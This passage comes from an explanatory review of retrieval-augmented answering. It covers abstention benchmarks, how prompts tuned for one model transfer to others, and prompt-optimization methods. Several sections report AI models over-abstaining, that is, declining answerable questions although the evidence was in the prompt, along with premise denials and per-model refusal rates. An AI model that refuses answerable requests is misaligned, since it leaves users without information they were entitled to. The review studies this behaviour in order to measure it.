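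Telling Llama 3.2 90B to draw fairly on all parts of the text and to avoid omitting details made its recall more even. But in English, the share of the answer that the text supported fell from 70.5% to 61.5%, so the model also added more from outside the text. When the prompt asked for balance and also told the model to use only the supplied text, recall was again more even and the supported share rose to 78.7%.

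Asking the model to reason step by step raised the supported share slightly but lowered recall substantially. The answers were often less than half as long, because the reasoning used up much of the 1,024-token limit. A developer who checked only whether the text supported the answer would have preferred this prompt to the basic one, despite its lower recall.

Tao and colleagues describe the results for the other models as similar, except that the small Llama 3.2 3B often failed to write a coherent answer when asked to reason step by step. This suggests that a prompt's effect depends on the model, but they did not estimate how strongly it does or separate essential facts from minor details.

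## Benchmarks of declining to answer: the effect of "say you do not know"

A model can also leave out every fact at once by declining to answer. The computer shop's fallback instruction, to reply "I could not find this" if the documents lack the answer, does not cover partial evidence. When the passages contain five of the six facts about returning a laptop, several replies are defensible:

| Reply when the passages contain five of the six facts | Completeness | Evidence use rate |
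|---|---|---|
| "I could not find this." | 0/6 = 0.00 | 0/5 = 0.00 |
| "You can use a prepaid label, but I could not find full instructions." | 1/6 = 0.17 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| All five facts, and a note that the refund date is missing | 5/6 = 0.83 | 5/5 = 1.00 |

Three models could find the same facts in the passages and still give these three replies if they had different confidence thresholds for giving a full answer.

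*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) discusses a scoring rule that makes such a threshold explicit. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0, and declining to answer earns t. If the model has probability p of being correct, answering earns p points on average, so it should answer only when p is greater than t. A model that is 70% likely to be right should answer if t is 0.5 and decline if t is 0.8. The shop's instruction gives no value for t, so the threshold depends on how each developer trained its model.

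To follow a stated threshold, a model also needs a usable estimate of p. Naming an abstention reply in the prompt does not supply that estimate, but it can still make the model abstain more often. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models true-or-false logic questions and then added "Unknown" as a third option. Every question had a definite answer, yet the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. On the harder of two question sets, the rate was 69.4% for GPT-5.4-nano and 38.6% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" had a similar effect.

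Ling and colleagues conclude that the models could have answered the questions they declined, because the models got about 66% of them right once the extra option was removed. But guessing alone would get 50% right, and a model that can answer a share k of the questions and guesses the rest scores k + (1 − k)/2. A score of 66% corresponds to k = 0.32, so the models may have been able to answer only about a third of the questions they declined.

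### Correct abstention, over-abstention and premise denial

*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) is a test of declining to answer, built from the wiki of the video game Minecraft. The search system could find only pages as they stood on 31 March 2025. Those pages contain the answers to 700 questions, while the answers to another 300 appear only on pages created later.

One of the 300 questions is how many armor points copper horse armor provides. Gemma 4 31B correctly abstained, replying that the passages did not contain the answer and listed only other kinds of horse armor. Qwen3 32B, with thinking switched on, replied that copper horse armor was not a recognized item and would provide 0 points. Thakur and colleagues call this a premise denial, because the model rejects an assumption in the question without enough evidence. The armor exists in the current game and provides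 4 points.

Over-abstention means declining to answer when the available evidence is sufficient. In one example, the question was which mob (a creature in the game) would make a cave spider run away. The top passage stated that cave spiders "are scared of armadillos", but Gemini 2.5 Flash replied that the context did not contain the answer.

Counting premise denials as abstentions can change a comparison of models considerably. Command A acknowledged that it lacked the answer to 69.7% of the unanswerable questions, and the Qwen3.5 models did so for 35.1%. With premise denials included, the figures would be 72.0% and 73.9%. A shop has good reason to distinguish the two. If it introduced prepaid labels last week and its documents are a month old, "I could not find this" sends the customer to a human, while "We do not offer prepaid labels" misinforms them.

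### One fallback sentence in 27 models

Thakur and colleagues gave 27 models the same prompt and five retrieved passages per question. They ran 13 of the models both with and without thinking (written reasoning before the answer), which made 40 configurations. For 91.0% of the answerable questions, the five passages included the one the researchers had used to write the question.

The prompt instructed the models to answer concisely, with step-by-step instructions where applicable, and allowed them to use their own knowledge. The fallback instruction applied "if the provided context or your own knowledge does not contain the answer". The researchers meant the model to decline only if both sources lacked the answer, but read literally, the instruction could also require a refusal when either source lacks it. The prescribed reply mentions only the context. Thakur and colleagues did not test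 a clearer wording, so some of the differences between models may come from how each model interpreted the "or".

The attempt rate is the share of answerable questions that a model tries to answer. A language model sorted the replies into abstentions, premise denials and attempted answers, and agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 96% of a sample of 70. Three other language models graded accuracy and gave half credit for partly correct answers. These are five of the 40 configurations:

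| Configuration | Attempt rate | Correct abstention | Accuracy on attempted questions | Accuracy on all answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without thinking | 78.7% | 87.7% | 72.2% | 56.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking | 96.0% | 73.7% | 72.6% | 69.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B, without thinking | 95.7% | 83.3% | 72.6% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99.6% | 33.0% | 73.2% | 72.9% |
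| Qwen3-Next 80B-A3B | 99.4% | 13.0% | 72.4% | 72.0% |

All five were about equally accurate when they tried to answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking declined far more often than GPT-4.1 mini, so someone who saw only the last column might wrongly conclude that it understood the passages much less well.

Accuracy on all answerable questions equals the attempt rate multiplied by accuracy on attempted questions. For Gemini with thinking off, that is 0.787 × 72.2% = 56.8%. Turning thinking on raised this accuracy by 12.9 points. The change in attempt rate alone would have raised it by 12.5 points, so Gemini's lower accuracy with thinking off came almost entirely from declining more questions.

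Retrieval failures cannot explain all these refusals. With thinking turned off, Gemini declined about 149 of the 700 answerable questions. The target passage was missing for only 63 of the 700, so Gemini declined at least 86 questions whose prompts contained the target passage.

In return, Gemini correctly abstained more often without thinking, on 263 of the 300 unanswerable questions compared with 221 with thinking. The net increase of 42 failures with thinking consisted of 19 more premise denials and 23 more attempted answers.

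With thinking, Gemini declined 163 fewer questions across the whole test (121 answerable and 42 unanswerable) and earned the equivalent of 90 more correct answers. Under the scoring rule with t, the more cautious setting, without thinking, scores higher only if an abstention is worth more than 90/163 = 0.55 of a correct answer. If every question had an answer in the documents, that threshold would rise to 90/121, or about 0.75. A shop whose documents cover nearly everything customers ask therefore has less reason to choose the cautious setting than a shop whose documents have many gaps.

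Gemini's accuracy on the questions it answered was almost the same without thinking (72.2%) as with it (72.6%), so the extra refusals did little to filter out errors. If it had mainly declined questions it would have got wrong, its accuracy on the rest should have been higher without thinking.

### The effect of thinking depends on the model

Thinking made Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to decline, but it had the opposite effect in some other models. With thinking, Qwen3 8B's correct abstention rate rose from 35.0% to 63.4%, while its attempt rate barely changed, from 99.1% to 98.4%. But in the newer Qwen3.5 27B, correct abstention fell from 36.0% to 15.6%.

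The six Qwen3 models gained 11.6 points on average and the other seven lost 11.6, so the average change over all 13 models was only −0.9 points. The results were more consistent without retrieved passages, where thinking significantly lowered correct abstention in eight of the 13 models and significantly raised it in none.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found a similar decline in correct abstention after training for reasoning. The study compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from, using questions with missing information, false premises or no known answer. The reasoning models abstained correctly 24% less often on average. They often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but not in their final answers. A system prompt that described when to abstain raised abstention in both kinds of model.

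A developer who switches on thinking to get more complete answers may therefore also change how often the model declines, and should measure both.

### Restricting the model to the passages

Unlike the Minecraft prompt, the shop's template also tells the model to use only the documents. Thakur and colleagues tested the effect of this instruction with a context-only prompt from another benchmark. They gave nine configurations of six open models only the top retrieved passage for each of 299 answerable and 243 unanswerable questions.

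With the context-only prompt, the models declined to answer 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 33% to 78% of the answerable ones. With the original prompt, they declined 5% to 19% of the answerable questions.

Many of these refusals followed the instruction correctly, because the single passage was the target passage for only 46% of the answerable questions. A model that followed it perfectly might decline the other 54%. The configuration that declined 78% of the answerable questions must have declined at least 24% despite having the target passage. The one that declined 33% must have answered at least 21% without that passage, perhaps from memory. The same restriction was therefore too strong for one configuration and too weak for another, although a different passage may sometimes have contained the answer.

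### Over-abstention with the evidence in the prompt

*LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) measured over-abstention without this complication. Every answerable question came with all the passages needed to answer it, mixed at random with irrelevant ones. The companies and products were fictional, so the models could not answer from memory. The prompt instructed the models to answer from the context and to say so if they could not.

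| Model | Over-abstention, Japanese | Over-abstention, English | Correct abstention, Japanese | Correct abstention, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.8% | 37.0% | 95.0% | 96.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.4% | 22.2% | 60.0% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5 | 3.7% | 9.3% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3.7% | 1.9% | 78.3% | 86.7% |

Claude Sonnet 4 was the best of the 15 models at declining when it should and the worst at answering when it could. However, Llama-3.1-8B declined more often than GPT-5 when it could have answered, and less often when it should have declined. A difference in caution alone cannot explain this, so Llama was also worse at identifying whether the passages contained the answer.

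The sample is small, with 54 answerable questions in each language. Claude's 37.0% is 20 refusals, with a 95% interval of roughly 25% to 50%. The English questions were translations of the Japanese ones, so the gap between Claude's two rates suggests that refusal rates can depend on the language as well as the model.

More recent models differ even more widely. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on questions about Arctic science. When the correct answer was present, the Gemini models declined 6.0% to 6.4% of the time, the Claude models 36.1% to 48.5%, and ChatGPT Astra 63.0%. Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one increased how often the models declined by only 5 percentage points on average. Most of the difference between these models therefore came from their tendency to decline whether or not the correct answer was present.

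### One added sentence in three small models

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the fallback instruction. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) does so in three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. One prompt instructed the model to answer using only the context. Another added one sentence instructing the model to abstain if the context did not contain enough information.

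The table shows how often each model answered questions from Natural Questions. The prompt contained either five passages with the evidence or five related passages without the answer:

| Model | Evidence present, before | Evidence present, after | Evidence missing, before | Evidence missing, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 89.0% | 56.2% | 26.7% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.4% | 89.4% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
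| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.0% | 90.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the extra sentence, Phi nearly stopped answering without evidence, but the share of questions it declined despite having the evidence rose from 11.0% to 43.8%. Qwen already declined every question without evidence, so the extra sentence could not improve on that.

The first prompt's required output format already included a choice between "answer" and "abstain", so the table shows the effect of adding an explicit rule to that option. A template without the option might show a larger change.

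Adding "say you do not know" to the prompt removed incorrect answers as well as correct ones. Across the three models and two datasets, it turned 378 answers into abstentions even though the evidence was present. Of these answers, 173 had matched the reference exactly. Another 134 had shared some words with it, so some of them may have been correct answers in different wording. The remaining 71 had shared no words with it.

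Setiawan also asked the models to reason step by step about whether the context was sufficient. Compared with the single sentence, this raised Llama's answer rate from 89.4% to 91.6% and lowered Phi's from 56.2% to 51.0%. On HotpotQA, Llama's rate rose from 89.2% to 94.6% and Phi's fell from 63.0% to 60.2%.

The fallback sentence was much less effective when a passage contained a planted wrong answer. The models still answered 41.6% of those questions, because the context appeared to contain enough information.

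### Why one fallback wording does not suit every model

Suppose that a lenient fallback instruction makes a model answer when it estimates at least a 0.4 chance that the passages are sufficient, and a strict one raises this threshold to 0.7. Two invented models receive the same passages but estimate that chance differently:

| Question | What the shop wants | Model E's estimate | Model F's estimate |
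|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty, with every fact in the passages | Answer | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Laptop return, with five of the six facts | Answer with what is there | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Next year's opening hours, with no facts | Decline | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Each wording works for only one of the two models. Model F makes up the opening hours under the lenient wording, and model E declines the laptop question under the strict one. No single threshold works for both, because E needs one of at most 0.50 and F needs one above 0.60.

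Models also differ in how much they respond to changes in wording. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used a prompt that told the model to abstain if its confidence fell below a stated threshold. The prompt worked in GPT-4o, but Gemma 3 27B abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. Of 20 paraphrases of the prompt, 13 made Gemma abstain more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%.

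Other parts of the conversation can also make models abstain more often. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave models partial evidence about a claim. When a user insisted on the claim, abstention rose by 38.0 points in gpt-oss, 15.4 in Qwen3.5 and 7.6 in Gemma, and stayed near zero in Nemotron. The user also asked the model to confirm the claim, so the rise may reflect that request as well as the pressure.

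Changing the threshold also cannot help a model that rates unanswerable questions as highly as answerable ones, because it only trades one kind of error for the other. Thakur and colleagues found this trade-off even in models trained specifically to abstain. Trust-Align 3B abstained correctly on 89.3% of unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% for its base model, but attempted only 43.6% of answerable ones. The answerable questions it declined were not much harder than the others. The 40 main configurations averaged 65.7% accuracy on them, compared with 68.5% on all answerable questions.

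For the laptop question, the shop could replace its all-or-nothing rule with an instruction to report the available facts and name the missing ones. This would remove one reason to refuse, but the model would still have to recognise which facts are missing. Thakur and colleagues, Itai and colleagues, and Setiawan did not test such an instruction.

### How much of an incomplete answer refusals explain

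If a refusal counts as zero, average completeness over answerable questions is the attempt rate multiplied by the average completeness of the attempted answers. A model that attempts 80% of questions and states 80% of the required facts in those answers scores 0.64, the same as a model that attempts every question and states 64% of the facts. A better fallback instruction could help the first model, but the second already attempts every question and can improve only by omitting fewer facts.

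Refusals explain only part of the lost accuracy in the Minecraft results. GPT-4.1 mini fell 27.1 points short of full accuracy on the answerable questions, and only about 0.3 of those points came from declining. Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking, which had the lowest attempt rate of the 40 configurations, fell 43.2 points short. It would recover 15.4 of those points if it attempted every question and was as accurate as on the ones it did attempt. The rest came from wrong or partly correct answers, and the accuracy scores do not separate errors from omissions.

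Benchmarks also differ in how they classify partial, hedged replies. Kirichenko and colleagues count a reply as an abstention if it answers only part of the question. Thakur and colleagues count a reply as an attempt if it says the information is missing but then answers anyway. The reply that mentions the prepaid label and then declines to answer further could therefore count as an abstention in one benchmark and an attempt in the other. Neither classification records that the model left out four facts it had been given.

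## Experiments that reuse one model's tuned prompt in another model

If a shop relaxes its fallback instruction to suit model E, the same prompt will make model F give made-up opening hours. Developers face the same problem whenever they tune a prompt for one model and then switch to another that is cheaper, more accurate or easier to host. Researchers test how often a tuned prompt still helps after a switch by tuning it on one model and running it unchanged on others.

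Most of these experiments use coding, chess or text classification instead of RAG, and they measure accuracy, not completeness. They show how much a prompt's benefit depends on the model, but not whether answers omit more facts when a prompt is reused in a different model.

### The transfer matrix

A transfer matrix has a row for each source model, on which the researchers tuned a prompt, and a column for each target model, on which they ran it. An extra row for the original prompt gives a baseline. The shop's matrix might contain these invented completeness scores:

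| Template | Run on model A | Run on model B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Tuned on model A | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Tuned on model B | 0.60 | 0.85 |

Let S(t, p) be the score of target model t with prompt p. The original prompt is p₀, the prompt tuned on the source model is pₛ, and the prompt tuned on the target itself is pₜ. Then

gain over the baseline = S(t, pₛ) − S(t, p₀)

gap to the target's own prompt = S(t, pₛ) − S(t, pₜ)

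Model B's tuned template raises model A's completeness by 0.10 over its baseline, while model A's tuned template lowers model B's by 0.05. Both models score 0.20 lower with the borrowed template than with their own tuned one, so a tester who made only that comparison would not notice that borrowing helped A and hurt B. Looking only at A's gain over its baseline could also mislead the tester, who might keep B's template and miss the further 0.20 that A's own would add.

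*PromptBridge* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "model drifting" for the change in performance when a developer replaces the model. It measures this as the gap between the new model's score with the reused prompt and its score with its own best prompt. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Llama-3.1-70B solved 68.7% with the prompt tuned for GPT-5 and 79.5% with its own, a gap of 10.8 points. Llama also solved 68.7% with the default prompt, so GPT-5's prompt gave it no overall gain or loss. In the other direction, GPT-5 solved 97.0% with Llama's prompt and 99.4% with its own, a difference of about four problems.

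The scores with a model's own prompt may be slightly too high, because Wang and colleagues tuned each prompt on 50 problems that apparently came from HumanEval itself.

### Opposite results on text classification and chess

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, found that a prompt tuned for one model mostly made no difference or did slight harm when used in another. They used ANLI, a test in which a model decides whether a passage supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. They tuned a system prompt for each of eleven Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini models, then ran it on the other ten. Across the 110 pairs, accuracy fell on average by 1.4% from the receiving model's baseline, or about six of the 400 test questions. Using model A's prompt in model B also had a different effect from using B's prompt in A.

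This average understates how many answers changed, because most of the gains and losses cancelled out. With a borrowed prompt, a target model gave the same answer as before on 90.4% of the 400 questions, so about 38 answers changed.

The optimizer ran for only 20 steps of 20 examples each, so some of the prompts may not have been very good to begin with. The average change from the baseline does not show whether a prompt helps only its source model or helps no model.

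On chess puzzles, prompts tuned for one model raised another model's accuracy more often than they lowered it. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) started eight models from the same one-sentence instruction to find the single best move. They tuned the prompt for each model and tested it on 559 new puzzles. Tuning produced a new prompt for seven of the models, and the researchers ran each of these prompts on the seven other models. Accuracy rose in 31 of the 49 pairs, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. Some of these changes were tiny, since one puzzle changes accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points.

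Much of this success came from one source model, Jev 1.13, which chooses from a list of legal moves instead of writing text. Its prompt improved all seven other models, by 0.2 to 3.1 points. Of the 42 pairs that used another model's prompt, 24 improved. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 14.5% to 17.6% with Jev's prompt, but averaged only 16.3% with the best optimizer run on DeepSeek itself. A borrowed prompt can do better than a model's "own best prompt" because the latter is only the best one that a search has found.

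A large gain in the source model was a poor predictor of whether a prompt would help other models. Tuning helped Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite the most, raising its average from 26.3% to 33.9% with its best optimizer, but the tuned prompt lowered accuracy in five of the seven other models.

Lesort and colleagues chose each source prompt by its score on the same puzzles they used to test transfer. This probably exaggerates the source models' gains, and could exaggerate transfer too if a prompt happened to suit those puzzles. The short baseline instruction may also have made gains easier to achieve, because any sound advice about chess could improve on it.

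### Own and borrowed prompts on software tasks

Faisal, Devanbu and Ahmed (2026), in *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks*, compared transferred prompts with both the baseline and the target model's own prompt. They ran four small Qwen and Gemma models on programming problems with and without thinking. Larger models then examined the cases where thinking had changed whether the answer was right, and condensed the lessons into short advice for the prompt. In the transfer tests, the small models received this advice and answered without thinking.

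| Task | Gain with own prompt (points) | Gain with another model's prompt (points) | Tests in which the borrowed prompt helped | Tests in which it hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict whether a program will fail, and with which error | 6.0 | 4.4 | 48 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| Write a program (LiveCodeBench) | 3.6 | 2.7 | 34 of 48 | 9 of 48 |
| Find an input that fits a program's behaviour | 3.5 | −0.7 | 32 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
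| Predict a program's output | 0.8 | −0.7 | 34 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| All | 3.5 | 1.3 | 148 of 228 | 68 of 228 |

Each test pairs a source model with a target model on one part of the data. For predicting errors and writing programs, borrowed prompts kept about three quarters of the gain from the target model's own tuned prompt. For finding inputs, slightly more than half of the borrowed prompts helped, but the losses were larger than the gains, so there was no overall gain.

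Reusing another model's tuned prompt produced an average gain of 1.3 points over the baseline, compared with 3.5 points from a model's own tuned prompt. Reuse therefore lost more than half of the available improvement, which a comparison with the baseline alone would not show.

### Task guidance and corrections of one model's habits

One likely reason for the mixed results is that a tuned prompt combines task instructions with corrections for the source model's tendencies. "Give every step and deadline in the documents" could help any model that answers the laptop question. "Use no more than 40 words" might suit a model that tends to write long answers, but it could make one that already writes short answers leave out the charger and the prepaid label.

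Several results fit this explanation. For example, prompts for predicting errors transferred well in Faisal and colleagues' study. One of these prompts gave general guidance on how to do the task, telling the model to trace the program step by step with the actual input and report the first failure.

*Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result on Dyck, a task about nested brackets. Instructions tuned on Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the score of the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro from 72.5% to 80.0% and that of the smaller Flash-Lite from 42.5% to 47.5%. The paper attributes these gains to general logical rules of thumb, but the result covers only one task and one model family, so the gains could also come from similarities in how the three models respond to instructions.

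*A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* reports that, on a task with 128,000 labelled examples, instructions about meaning transferred reliably between model families, but instructions that enforced an output structure or relied on one provider's formatting needed changes. For the shop, this suggests that "use only the documents" may need less revision than the delimiters and the output format. However, following that same instruction can still make one model decline to answer far more often than another.

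Faisal and colleagues also tested whether prompts transfer because models make the same mistakes. If so, a borrowed prompt should be especially good at fixing problems that both the source and the target had failed. It fixed 21.3% of those problems, compared with 47.3% of the problems that only the target had failed, so shared mistakes do not seem to be the main reason for transfer. However, problems that both models failed are probably harder. The models also gave only one answer per problem, with some randomness, so a target could get an easier problem right on the second attempt by chance.

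Some of the advice warned against mistakes that the source model had made when it used thinking. When each model used its own prompt, removing these warnings raised accuracy by 3.6 points on finding inputs, but lowered it by 1.4 points on predicting errors and 1.5 points on writing programs. Finding inputs was also a task where borrowed prompts failed on average. Focusing too much on one model's mistakes could explain both results, but Faisal and colleagues did not test borrowed prompts without the warnings.

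The chess prompts are harder to interpret. Flash Lite's best prompts were about 78% worked examples and 22% chess advice by length. The examples may have suited Flash Lite better than the other models, but Lesort and colleagues did not test the two parts separately.

### Model size and family

Well before the current optimizers existed, researchers noticed that good prompts transfer poorly. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) collects several of these findings. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu and colleagues (2022) changed only the order of the worked examples in a prompt. The orders' rankings in a 2.7-billion-parameter model and a 175-billion-parameter model had a correlation of just 0.05. One order gave 88.7% accuracy in one size of GPT-2 and 51.6% in another. In *Mind Your Format*, Voronov and colleagues (2024) found that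 the best templates did not transfer even within a model family.

*Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021), a survey of early prompting research, describes results from Perez and colleagues (2021) on reusing prompts across models. Prompts chosen with many validation examples worked well in other models of similar size, while prompts chosen with only a few examples transferred less well. Neither kind transferred well between models of very different sizes.

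Wang and colleagues found the same problem in newer models. Moving a tuned prompt from Llama-3.1-70B to Llama-3.1-8B, or from Qwen3-32B to Qwen3-8B, led to large performance losses. On xCodeEval, a set of competitive programming problems, the relative loss reached 50% to 70%.

However, Cheng, Li and colleagues found in *S2LPP* that the same prompts worked best for question answering in models of different sizes. They used a small model to choose templates for a larger one, which saves money. Question answering is closer to RAG than chess or programming is, so this result is encouraging for the shop. But a template can be the best of several in two models and still produce answers with more facts in one than in the other.

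Jev's chess prompt worked in models from several companies, and the Dyck instructions helped both a smaller and a larger Gemini model. These findings do not support a simple rule that similarity between models determines whether a prompt transfers.

Vera Zúñiga looked for such a rule in an experiment without any task. He repeatedly gave a model its last two tokens, added the most probable next token, and recorded how often the model ended up repeating one token forever. When he put the same nine-token fragment of a table of contents in front, this share rose to at least 0.98 in two models and fell to 0.02 or less in four others. Neither the length of the added text, nor its content, nor the kind of model reliably predicted whether the share would rise or fall. The repetition mostly disappeared when he gave the models 16 tokens instead of two, so the experiment provides little evidence about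 a RAG prompt with thousands. It does suggest that the interaction between model and prompt does not come only from how models follow instructions.

### Prompts reduced to what one model needs

Developers also shorten prompts to save money, and a shortened prompt may lack something that another model needs. Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, started with worked examples of turning programming requests into logical expressions. For each of six models, their software deleted pieces of the examples as long as the model's output for two test inputs stayed the same. This removed 65% of the characters on average.

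They then ran each shortened prompt on the other five models. Of the 30 pairs, 22 produced usable output at temperature 0, and these matched the full prompt's results 78.1% of the time on average. Counting the eight failed pairs as zero lowers the average to 57%. These figures measure how well a shortened prompt preserves the full prompt's results, so they are not comparable with the gains from tuning.

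Qwen-2.5-32b's prompt, about 63 tokens long, worked perfectly in Qwen but produced no usable output in any other model. When the researchers repeated the process at a temperature of 0.5, Qwen's shortened prompt kept about 97 tokens and worked in all five other models, with an average match of 93.4%. The extra text probably helped, but the temperature change could also have made a difference.

The shop could make a similar mistake if it tested only model B. If B lists all the facts with or without the instruction "include every step", the shop might delete the instruction as unnecessary, and model A might then omit facts.

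### Adapting a prompt to the new model

A developer can retune the prompt from scratch after each switch to a new model, but this requires test questions and many model calls for every task. PromptBridge is instead designed to learn how prompts for the old model differ from prompts for the new one, and then apply the same changes to other prompts.

Wang and colleagues first used an automatic search to tune prompts for both models on 54 practice tasks. GPT-5 then compared each pair of tuned prompts and described the changes that recurred. To adapt a prompt for a new task, GPT-5 used this description to rewrite the old prompt for the new model. This step needs no test questions from the new task.

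The table shows the share of programming problems that two target models solved. The starting prompt came from GPT-4o:

| Prompt | Llama-3.1-70B, HumanEval | Llama-3.1-70B, CodeContests | o3, HumanEval | o3, CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's prompt, unchanged | 68.7% | 20.2% | 92.3% | 48.6% |
| Rewritten by GPT-5 without the description | 78.7% | 19.8% | 92.7% | 31.9% |
| Adapted with PromptBridge | 79.9% | 23.8% | 97.2% | 56.4% |
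| Tuned on the target | 79.5% | – | 98.4% | 58.8% |

PromptBridge scored close to direct tuning where both results are available. Asking GPT-5 to rewrite the prompt for a named model worked almost as well for Llama on HumanEval. The same method lowered o3's score on CodeContests by almost 17 points, so a rewrite that sounds suitable for a model can perform much worse than the original prompt.

Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4o's prompt in these tests can also be seen as a default prompt, so some of the improvement may come from replacing an untuned prompt rather than from undoing adjustments for GPT-4o. They also transferred prompts that they had tuned on the old model. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix problems in real software, PromptBridge raised o3's success rate by 27.4% compared with the unchanged prompt, but GPT-4o's by only 2.5%. These are relative increases,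 not percentage points.

The benefit was less consistent in a system that divides programming among four agents. When all four switched from GPT-4o to Llama, the system solved 87.6% of the problems with the old prompts and 87.8% with the adapted ones. When only the planning agent switched, adapting its prompt lowered the result from 92.1% to 87.2%. In one travel-planning test, o3 produced one fully acceptable plan out of 180 with GPT-4o's tuned prompts, four with the adapted prompts and three with the default prompts. These differences are too small to mean much.

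Other methods also reuse work from the old model. *Learning from Contrastive Prompts* (2024) uses feedback from the old model while tuning the prompt on the new one. The resulting prompts were typically as good as or better than prompts tuned from scratch, even when the old model was weaker. In *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models*, automatically translated prompts matched those by human experts and reduced manual revisions by 97%.

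Before using any of these methods for RAG, a developer would have to decide how the search should score prompts. For its programming tasks, PromptBridge's search gave 80% of the weight to task performance and 20% to properties such as valid code. Correctness scores do not penalise omissions, so the developer would also need to score completeness. Wang and colleagues leave changes in wordiness and style between models to future work.

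## Model comparisons repeated after tuning the prompt for each model

A prompt tuned for one model often loses much of its benefit on another, so a developer choosing between models can tune a prompt for each before comparing them. Several research groups have compared models both with the same static prompt for every model and with prompts tuned for each. The ranking often changed, although some of the changes were too small to be reliable.

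### How prompt optimization works

Prompt optimization is an automatic search for instructions or worked examples that raise a model's score. The developer supplies a starting prompt, a scoring method, and sets of training and validation questions. The search uses the training questions to develop candidate prompts and the validation questions to choose between them. The developer keeps a third set, the test questions, for the final score.

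*Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (2026) gives a general formula for one round of the search:

p_new = Π[p ⊕ ρ(p, φ)]

Here p is the current prompt and φ is the feedback from running it. The step ρ proposes a change, ⊕ applies it, and Π accepts or rejects the result.

TextGrad, which Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, introduced, uses written criticism as the feedback. Its name compares this criticism to the gradients that guide the training of neural networks, but the criticism is ordinary text with no slopes or other calculus behind it. For model A in the computer shop, one round with a validation check might go like this:

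1. **Run.** Model A answers five training questions. For the laptop question, it gives only the 30-day limit and the prepaid label.
2. **Score.** A judge compares the answer with the reference and notes that the order number, the personal data and the charger are missing.
3. **Propose.** Another language model, the critic, reads the prompt, the answers and the judge's comments. It suggests asking for every condition and deadline, and rewrites the prompt accordingly.
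4. **Validate.** Model A answers the validation questions with the new prompt.
5. **Keep.** The software keeps the new prompt if it scores higher than the old one, and otherwise returns to the old one.

In a TextGrad example from Yuksekgonul and colleagues, the starting prompt contained instructions to think step by step and answer in a fixed format. The optimized prompt also included instructions to list each item with its quantity, add up the list and check the total. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.9%. *RLPE* (2026) still uses TextGrad as a baseline, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the critic.

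MIPROv2 can add worked examples as well as rewrite the instruction. It is part of DSPy, an open-source framework for building programs out of language-model calls. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) describes its steps. MIPROv2 first runs the model on training questions and saves the answers that score well as possible examples. A language model then writes several candidate instructions, based on a summary of the data, the saved examples and the results so far. MIPROv2 tries combinations of instructions and examples on validation questions, and after each trial it updates a statistical estimate of which untested combinations look promising. It returns the combination with the best validation score.

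For the shop, one saved example might be a laptop answer with all six facts, which could show the model how thorough to be without an instruction about length. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (2024), which introduced the original MIPRO, found that tuning the examples alone beat tuning the instruction alone on most tasks, and that tuning both generally worked best.

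A candidate prompt can also score best on the validation questions by luck, and the risk grows with the number of candidates. In one test in *SPLICE* (2026), a search gained 5.9 points on the questions it used for selection but only 0.1 points on questions it had not used. A comparison of models with tuned prompts therefore needs test questions that were not used to choose the prompts.

### Five models on two tasks with retrieved context

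Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, tested whether tuning changes which model looks best. The researchers, from the business software company SAP and Stanford University, compared five models from 2024 on eight datasets. For confidentiality, they call the models A to E. A, B and C are closed models, D is an open model with 8 billion parameters, and E is an open model with 123 billion. (Their models A and B are unrelated to the shop's.)

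Two of the datasets came from a company chatbot and used retrieved context. Copilot Help Docs has questions about product documentation. In Copilot Consultancy, the model plays a consultant who answers questions about the company's products. The context was part of each test question, so all five models received the same passages.

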